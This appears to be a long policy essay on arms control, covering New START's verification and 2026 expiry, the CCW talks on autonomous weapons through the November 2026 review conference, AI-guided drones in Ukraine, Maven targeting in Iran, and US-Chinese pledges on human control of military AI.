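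American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, because it made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes how this kind of monitoring worked under START. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile stage had to leave through one gate, past scales and measuring equipment. One inspector called the job "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

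Missiles on trucks were the hardest to count. The United States had first wanted to ban them because it could not reliably find them, but the Soviet Union refused. START instead made them very difficult to hide. Inspectors counted each missile as it left the factory, and its serial number went into a shared database. The owner had to announce when it moved between sites, and inspectors visiting a base could check serial numbers against the database. When a missile or launcher left service, the owner had to destroy it by a set procedure. To keep a secret missile, a country would have had to get it out of the factory unseen and then keep it away from every declared base, where an inspector might notice that it had no valid serial number.

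START also banned the parties from encrypting most of the signals a missile sends during a test flight, which help show how much it can carry. Under the treaty's rules for destroying weapons, a party that wanted to remove a bomber from the count had to cut off its tail and wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two.

New START dropped the permanent factory monitors. By then the United States had tracked Russia's missiles for 15 years, and Russia was adding fewer than ten a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s. Russia still had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two sides would exchange flight data on up to five launches, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

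The treaty's most intrusive check was on how many warheads each missile carried, a problem that SALT I had avoided. The two sides exchanged lists of these numbers. Inspectors then arrived at a base at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

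A few such checks each year could reveal widespread cheating. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors had chosen ten missiles a year at random, they would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year and a 96% chance within three years. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance in the first year would have been about 10%.

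Small-scale cheating could have gone unnoticed for years, but it would have gained Russia very little, because a few dozen extra warheads would not have let it destroy the American submarines at sea. The response window is the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. That window was long, so imperfect checks were good enough. A limit on military AI might allow much less time, because a state can copy new software to thousands of machines in a day.

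New START ran to several hundred pages and still left things out. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. It also described a mobile launcher as sitting on a "self-propelled device", so critics asked whether a missile on a railway car would count, since a locomotive has to pull the car. The Congressional Research Service notes that other clauses covered such a launcher and that a joint commission existed to settle such questions.

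### What the treaties added to deterrence

Defenders of arms control argue first that it replaces guesses about the other side's weapons with facts. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This supposed "missile gap" helped to justify a large American build-up, but in 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union probably had no more than 25 launchers. Sceptics may fairly point out that this correction required no treaty. But satellites work better when the other side has agreed not to hide its weapons, and only inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone to count its warheads. The Congressional Research Service reports that General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2019 that New START still served American interests for this reason.

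The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026 (SIPRI's estimate), but none of the US–Soviet or US–Russian treaties obliged either country to destroy any warheads. The treaties limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads. START helped to cut each side's deployed long-range warheads from more than 10,000 to under 6,000 by 2001, but both governments could store the warheads they removed.

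The two countries made some of their largest cuts without a treaty. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. Thousands of weapons left service, though neither side inspected the other. Relations had improved so much that they did not need the usual years of bargaining.

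In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray drew on cases like this to argue that rivals who badly need arms control are too hostile to agree on it, while states friendly enough to agree hardly need it. The dates mostly fit his argument. The 1972 agreements were signed during a thaw, the INF Treaty under Gorbachev, START as the Cold War ended, and New START when Washington and Moscow were trying to repair relations.

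The history of New START partly supports Gray and partly answers him. Critics said in 2010 that Russia would cut its forces with or without a treaty. The figures that the two governments declared show that Russia was below the main limits from the start:

| | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads, February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,550 |
| Deployed warheads, September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
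| Deployed missiles and bombers, February 2011 | 882 | 521 | 700 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers, September 2022 | 659 | 540 | 700 |

So the treaty did not force Russia to disarm. But in September 2022, seven months into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia declared one warhead fewer than the limit, which suggests it was still counting its warheads against the limit. Inspections had also continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The best answer to Gray is that an agreement states sign when they are on good terms can still be useful after relations worsen.

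Brendan Green makes a different objection in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), arguing that American leaders in the 1970s never fully accepted a nuclear stalemate and that they used arms control to compete. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, while Congress was reluctant to pay for more. Limits on numbers therefore suited the United States, which could put its effort into accuracy and tracking submarines, where its technology was ahead. The growth in warheads after SALT I fits this account well.

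Green's argument is weaker for the later treaties, which removed weapons that both sides had already paid for. It also doesn't show that the earlier limits were worthless, because rivals can sign a treaty for selfish reasons and still both be safer. Competition over the quality of weapons can still be dangerous, since more accurate missiles add to the pressure to fire early, but the ABM Treaty kept a race between missiles and missile defenses from adding to the danger.

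### Was fear enough?

Fear of nuclear war was intense in October 1962, but the first limits on long-range missiles came nine and a half years later. By then, the two countries could count each other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors, and the Soviet Union had caught up. Before it caught up, a freeze would have locked in an American lead that Soviet leaders would not accept, and American leaders had little reason to trade it away.

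A second war scare also had a delayed effect on arms control. In November 1983 some Soviet officials feared that the NATO exercise Able Archer was cover for a real attack. President Reagan was shaken when he later learned of this, and in January 1984 he spoke publicly of the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. But Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the two sides did not agree on the INF Treaty until Gorbachev led the Soviet Union.

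Fear gave both governments a reason to talk, and it quickly led to measures for which they gave up little, such as the hotline. Limits on the weapons they valued most also required roughly equal arsenals, a way to check compliance and leaders who wanted a deal. Without those conditions, fear tended to produce more weapons. Arms control may also have done less to prevent war than nuclear deterrence did, since the superpowers avoided fighting each other in the 1950s without any such limits.

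### How the treaties ended

The first treaty to end was the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in June 2002 because President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. American defences have remained small. According to *What comes after New START?*, published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, Russian and Chinese missiles could easily overwhelm the 44 interceptors that now protect the United States. Russia and China worry more about the defences the United States might build later.

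The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, so no inspector could settle the matter. American officials also disliked that the treaty left China free to build the same kind of missile. Russia has since fired Oreshnik missiles with conventional warheads at Ukraine, and the United States has placed a ground-based launcher in the Philippines. The treaty would have banned both the missiles and the launcher.

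New START nearly expired in 2021. The first Trump administration insisted on including China, and its negotiator put Chinese flags beside empty seats at a meeting with Russian officials in Vienna. China called this "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing", as CISAC recounts. Russia accepted a one-year freeze on warheads but not the inspections Washington wanted with it. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, two days before it was due to expire.

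Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 and made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. Inspections had not resumed since the pandemic, and now the two countries stopped exchanging data too. A Russian diplomat said this included warnings of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). But according to CISAC, the two countries still notify each other of long-range launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

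Russia appears to have stayed close to the limits even without inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites US government reports that found no large-scale activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. Both sides may have held back because each knew the other could quickly add warheads. Russia was also fighting an expensive war, so its restraint may have had little to do with the treaty.

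In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for one more year after the treaty expired, without inspections. Trump said it "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States gave no formal answer before the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for nuclear experts to work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports.

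American officials had some reasons to want more than Putin offered, since the old limits did not cover China, Russia's short-range weapons or some of its newer systems. But refusing the offer did not limit any of those. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that month about facing a fast Russian build-up and a Chinese one at the same time. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Reporters heard that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal deal along those lines. A senior American official replied, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

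### Arsenals without limits

With the treaty over, the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals if both added every warhead they could, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely. By the federation's estimates, the United States could load up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers, beginning within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 to its land-based missiles with much more time and money. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and load hundreds of weapons onto bombers.

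SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they have. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) note that the treaty's expiry removed official figures on deployed American and Russian forces from public debate. They put Russia's stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command has given a figure of about 4,600.

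Satellites could still support a simpler agreement. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for countries to help one another count silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers by satellite. This would not require inspectors to enter a hostile country, which nobody expects to happen soon. But it would have much of the same weakness as SALT I, because satellites alone cannot reliably count the warheads inside a missile.

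China makes a new treaty much harder to reach. Its arsenal grew from about 250 warheads in 2015 to about 620 in January 2026, and the US Defense Department expects 1,000 by 2030. The United States stockpiles about 3,700. China has long said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, so a common limit on launchers would constrain China most. Russia and the United States would be more constrained by a common limit on warheads.

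Past treaties rested on equality between two countries, and CISAC asks how that could work among three. If all three had equal forces, each would be exposed to the other two combined, as in Jackson and Nei's model of alliances. But the three cannot all have as many weapons as their two rivals combined. If the United States matched Russia and China combined, and Russia matched the United States and China combined, China could have no weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three such powers while they have unresolved disputes in several regions.

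US–Russian diplomacy on nuclear arms control was almost at a standstill for most of 2026. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on it and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

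Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared, as Reagan and Gorbachev had in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. A week later a Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, said the three foreign ministries would continue the work, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

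Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat the demand that the larger powers cut first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. This is mildly encouraging but may mean little, because Trump said on the morning of the summit that China had asked the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own build-up. China also has a weaker motive than the United States or Russia to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026).

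*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association after the summit, proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate. China would probably see this as a way to keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. CISAC suggests a smaller step, a single arrangement for all five countries to notify each other of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China. Like the 1963 hotline, the arrangement would cost little and would not require any country to give up weapons.

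## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles only after each had built more than a thousand. Diplomats tried to start earlier with autonomous weapons. Since 2014 they have discussed them in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of these weapons and some general rules, none of them binding. In November they allowed two more years to draft an "instrument", which may or may not be a treaty. When they made that decision, Russia and Ukraine were already sending AI-guided drones into battle, and the United States had used AI to help pick targets in Iran.

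### Thirteen years without a treaty

The CCW dates from 1980 and has separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or danger. Countries choose which protocols to join. The parties last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed blinding lasers. They tightened the rules on landmines in 1996, and in 2003 they adopted their most recent protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

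In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, urged governments to stop developing "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to hold an informal meeting on these weapons. After three such meetings they set up the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which is open to every party and consists largely of diplomats and military lawyers. Its first planned session, in 2017, was cancelled because several countries had not paid their dues. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

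In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft the contents of a treaty without first agreeing that the result would be one.

Governments that wanted faster progress also went to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. The Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and another by 166 to 3 in 2024. In 2025, 156 countries backed a third, but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that it merely encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. Russia voted against all three. The votes show how isolated the opponents are, but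 the resolutions are not legally binding.

### Ban some, regulate the rest

Few governments want to ban every autonomous weapon. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor could not react in time. Most proposals therefore have two tiers, banning the worst systems and limiting the others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has made the best-known proposal. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) would ban systems whose effects are unpredictable and systems that target people directly. It would limit all others by type of target, place, duration and scale. Under these rules, a drone could lawfully search for enemy radars over the open sea for an hour, but not search a town for anyone who looks like a soldier.

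*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's own draft, proposed a much narrower ban on weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also ruled out using a weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited". The laws of war already forbid most of this, so the ban would have added little.

The draft set more substantial limits on other systems. It said states should restrict how long a weapon could operate, over what area and how many times it could strike on its own. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself. It should not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, which matters for software that learns during use. The draft also said states should restrict these weapons to military objects, which might have kept them from targeting people. But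 because all these measures were introduced with "should", even a treaty with the same wording would have left governments a good deal of freedom.

### What counts as human control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread after the British campaign group Article 36 took it up in 2013. It expresses the idea that somebody should understand what a weapon is likely to hit and still be able to stop it, and that just switching it on is not enough.

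American officials have long preferred to speak of human judgment rather than human control. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording has a reasonable argument behind it, since a pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile has no control over it afterwards but has used judgment in deciding to fire. A strict demand for control might outlaw weapons that armies have used for generations, or stop a missile from correcting its aim. But a missile usually reaches its target within minutes, while a drone may search for hours, and a school bus could drive into the area long after an officer made the judgment.

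At the expert group's meeting in March 2026, the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that good faith would not protect civilians. Some countries also opposed the word "control" because it does not appear in the laws of war. Pakistan replied that the group should ask whether a safeguard works rather than whether the words are old.

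The same argument had just taken place in Washington between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic does not allow its model, Claude, to power fully autonomous weapons, and the government pressed it to change its terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The government then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and a rival, OpenAI, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its AI from directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

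In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). If the new directive requires less human control, OpenAI's contract will prohibit less too.

### The text of September 2026

After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group had until Friday 4 September to finish. That evening its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", which diplomats do to keep working past a deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of the next day, with 4 September as the official date.

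The report contains the first description of autonomous weapons that all the parties have accepted. The description is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that it covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a general category. It apparently leaves out a weapon that attacks a particular group of targets that soldiers have picked. So a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley would count, but one sent against a column of tanks that an officer had already identified might not.

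Agreement on the rest required large cuts. The chair dropped a paragraph against making, storing or transferring weapons states could not use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the day before, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but accepted it.

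More cuts followed on the last day. Tan, relaying an investigation by the Washington Post, describes a closed session with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists several of the same losses:

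| | Earlier drafts | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment |
| Making and storing unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" from both | No mention |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No mention |
| Quality of the system | Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | None of these terms |
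| Targets that AI has picked | A person reviews them before a strike | No such requirement |

The United States accepted the word "control" six months after refusing it. This was a real concession, but governments still disagree about what the word means. Turkey, which exports armed drones, put on record that the text did not require "constant direct human control" and created no new legal duties. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

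### The November conference

Two months later the CCW's parties held their Review Conference, which takes place every five years. The legal news service JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. This was not enough, because under the consensus rule a decision passes only if no party formally objects. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, at least one would object 72% of the time. In practice, objections come mostly from countries that have these weapons or want them, and others with similar doubts can stay quiet.

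The consensus rule keeps the military powers in the talks, because no majority can impose a text on them. It should also push both sides to make concessions, since neither can get an agreement without the other. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, tested this idea on the autonomous weapons talks with a new dataset and an analysis of the texts. Several great powers consistently opposed new rules while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence, and this combination made it harder for the sides to converge.

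Russia could refuse to join a treaty, but it also wants to stop others from writing one. It probably expects that a ban would put pressure on countries outside it too, for instance by making suppliers and partners reluctant to help them. At a planning meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. He said that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control.

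The United States told the same meeting that the experts needed more time, probably several years, to work out how existing law applies. It wanted countries to share their practices voluntarily. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them narrowly as weapons that nobody can stop and that evolve on their own, which few armies would want. In the month of the conference, Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding about human control of military AI, but it did not lead either government to support binding rules in Geneva.

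Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Panama suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat themselves. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. France and Germany took intermediate positions, with France favouring a mixture of binding and non-binding rules and Germany an "international instrument". According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

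Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers out, including the European Union. Delegates had to negotiate informally for much of the week. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said afterwards that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

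Thöni said the result proved that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Switzerland had wanted a binding agreement, but its foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". According to Stanciuc, several countries that wanted binding rules, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, had softened their demands in the last hours for fear of getting nothing. A diplomat on their side said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, 2026, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*).

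That judgement seems fair, because drafting an instrument goes a step beyond listing its possible elements. But Russia and the United States can still take back anything they gave up, since each can block the result in 2028.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made autonomy much more valuable to armies. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both sides jam these links. Many newer drones therefore carry a small computer that can take over for the last few hundred metres. The pilot picks a target on a screen, and the computer locks on to it and keeps steering the drone towards it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, seven drones would hit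 about one target without the guidance and about five with it.

A drone like this is usually not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. But it has most of the same equipment, and an army could use new software to let it choose targets itself. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could already search for and choose its own targets. Both armies also avoid jamming by using drones that a pilot controls through a long fibre-optic cable. So neither army has to give up human control, although the cable limits a drone's range and each pilot can fly only one drone at a time.

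It is hard to tell whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon against people. In 2021 UN investigators suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have attacked people autonomously in Libya, but they did not show that it had chosen its own targets. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Yet when it and the UN called for binding rules in 2026, neither could confirm that anyone had used the kind they were most worried about, according to Swissinfo. Wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the target, though it may show that a drone carried a computer. This would also make a treaty hard to verify.

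### Maven in Iran and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before the expert group met in Geneva. American forces used Maven, Palantir software that NATO has also bought, to find and rank targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Varella notes that the US military also kept using Claude despite the government's dispute with Anthropic.

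People could have checked the targets even at that speed. If a careful review takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in one 12-hour shift. The United States could easily assign that many people. It is much harder to find out whether it used enough people and whether they had good information.

One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials, recounted by Newsweek, blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what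 part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

The public does not yet know whether AI caused the mistake, made an old mistake harder to catch or had nothing to do with it. These possibilities call for different remedies. If the main cause was an outdated record that still listed the target as a military site, a person who checked the target against the same record would have approved it too. In that case, fresh satellite images, or an officer with time to follow up a warning, would have been more useful than a rule that a person must approve each strike.

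The Geneva text would not have covered the attack in any case, because people still decide whether to strike the targets that Maven recommends. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could fail to restrict the AI that already has the most influence on who dies in a war.

### Blinding lasers, banned early

The ICRC cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as proof that countries can ban a weapon before it spreads. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban in 1986, and the United States resisted it for years. By 1995 the weapons were close to use. American companies were developing portable lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale at arms fairs. The Pentagon changed its policy that September, after pressure from campaigners and members of Congress, and the CCW's parties adopted a ban in October. China, Russia and the United States have since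 joined it, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely.

The ban on blinding lasers covers only those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they needed for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and the ban doesn't apply if one of these blinds somebody by accident. Blinding enemy soldiers was useful, but armies already had plenty of other ways to put them out of action. Because the weapon added little, disapproval could be enough to restrain armies from using it, as with poison gas.

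Autonomy makes weapons much more useful, at least in Ukraine. An army can also add it to almost any weapon, whereas a blinding laser is a distinct device whose victims a doctor can examine. The laser ban is still a useful example for choosing what to ban. A rule against machines that hunt people would be about as easy to understand as the rule against blinding them, and it might arouse similar disgust. But soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so armies would give up far more under even this rule than they did under the laser ban.

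### Cluster munitions, banned without the main powers

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Some don't explode on landing and can kill people years later. In the last days of its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired so many cluster munitions that up to a million unexploded bomblets remained, by the UN's estimate. That November a group of countries asked the CCW to negotiate a ban, and its Review Conference refused.

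Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Only countries that endorsed that aim could take full part in the final negotiations, and a two-thirds majority could settle disagreements, so no country had a veto. In May 2008, 15 months after the first meeting, 107 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Britain had hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave them up during the talks. The treaty's members have since destroyed almost 1.5 million cluster munitions, which held 179 million bomblets.

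Disapproval of cluster munitions was not enough to restrain countries that expected to fight a large war. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine never joined the treaty banning them. The treaty may have had some influence on the Americans, who have hardly used these weapons since 2003 and whose last manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, and in 2023 the United States began to supply it with more. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared Russia.

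The consensus rule also worked against the military powers. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 countries opposed it because they thought it would make the newer ones seem acceptable, and the proposal failed.

### Which route suits autonomous weapons?

| | Blinding lasers | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
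| Forum | CCW | Outside the CCW | CCW so far |
| In wide use at the time? | No | Yes | AI-guided drones are; fully autonomous ones are hard to confirm |
| Did the main military powers accept a ban? | Yes | No | No |
| Time taken | 9 years from first proposal | 15 months from first meeting | 12 years of talks, no treaty |

Some observers and former military officers already want governments to consider leaving the CCW, The News International reports. A treaty negotiated outside it, like the one on cluster munitions, could come quickly and contain strong rules. But the countries that make or use most military drones, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine, would probably stay out, so the treaty would mainly bind countries that were unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons anyway. It might still discourage exports and lead some US allies to refuse to take part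 in certain operations.

Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Human Rights Watch cites a count by Stop Killer Robots that found 70 parties in favour of negotiations in September, five more than a majority. Such a conference could start talks even if some parties refused to agree to them, but the CCW's parties have always adopted protocols by consensus, so Russia could probably still block a new one.

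The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, offers a better model. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed and the United States never ratified it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could spend the next two years drafting the strongest text that the military powers will discuss, and announce now that they will put it to a General Assembly vote if a country blocks it in 2028. This would give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain that they don't have under the CCW's rules.

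The threat would work best if the text required things that armies could accept, such as a working off switch, a time limit on each mission and a record of who approved it. Officers have their own reasons to want these, such as preventing drones from attacking their own side. A ban on machines that target people matters more to civilians, but it is the rule the powers are most likely to reject, so it may have to go into a separate treaty without them.

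Neither route would be fast. The laser protocol took effect almost three years after its adoption. If the CCW's parties adopted a binding protocol at the end of 2028 and joined it at the same pace, it would take effect in autumn 2031, nine and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion turned Ukraine into a testing ground for these weapons.

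## US and Chinese pledges on human control of military AI

The Geneva talks need the consent of 128 countries, but the United States and China can make promises directly to each other. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in other military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes this understanding. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping either promise. The nuclear pledge is still worth having, because neither side would gain much by breaking it. The wider understanding is so vague that it would allow almost everything the two armed forces already do.

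### From The Hague to Shenzhen

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where China and the United States both supported a brief, general call for responsible use. The United States also presented its own Political Declaration. The first version called on states to keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, left this out. It called for armed forces to test their AI systems, train people not to trust them too much, and be able to switch off any that behaved in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

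At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, delegates put the nuclear clause into a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The United States endorsed it and China again declined. Yet when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the pledge, but Biden left office two months later.

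At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration of 20 principles, Reuters reported. The principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. By not signing, the United States moved away from the wider group, which China had never been close to.

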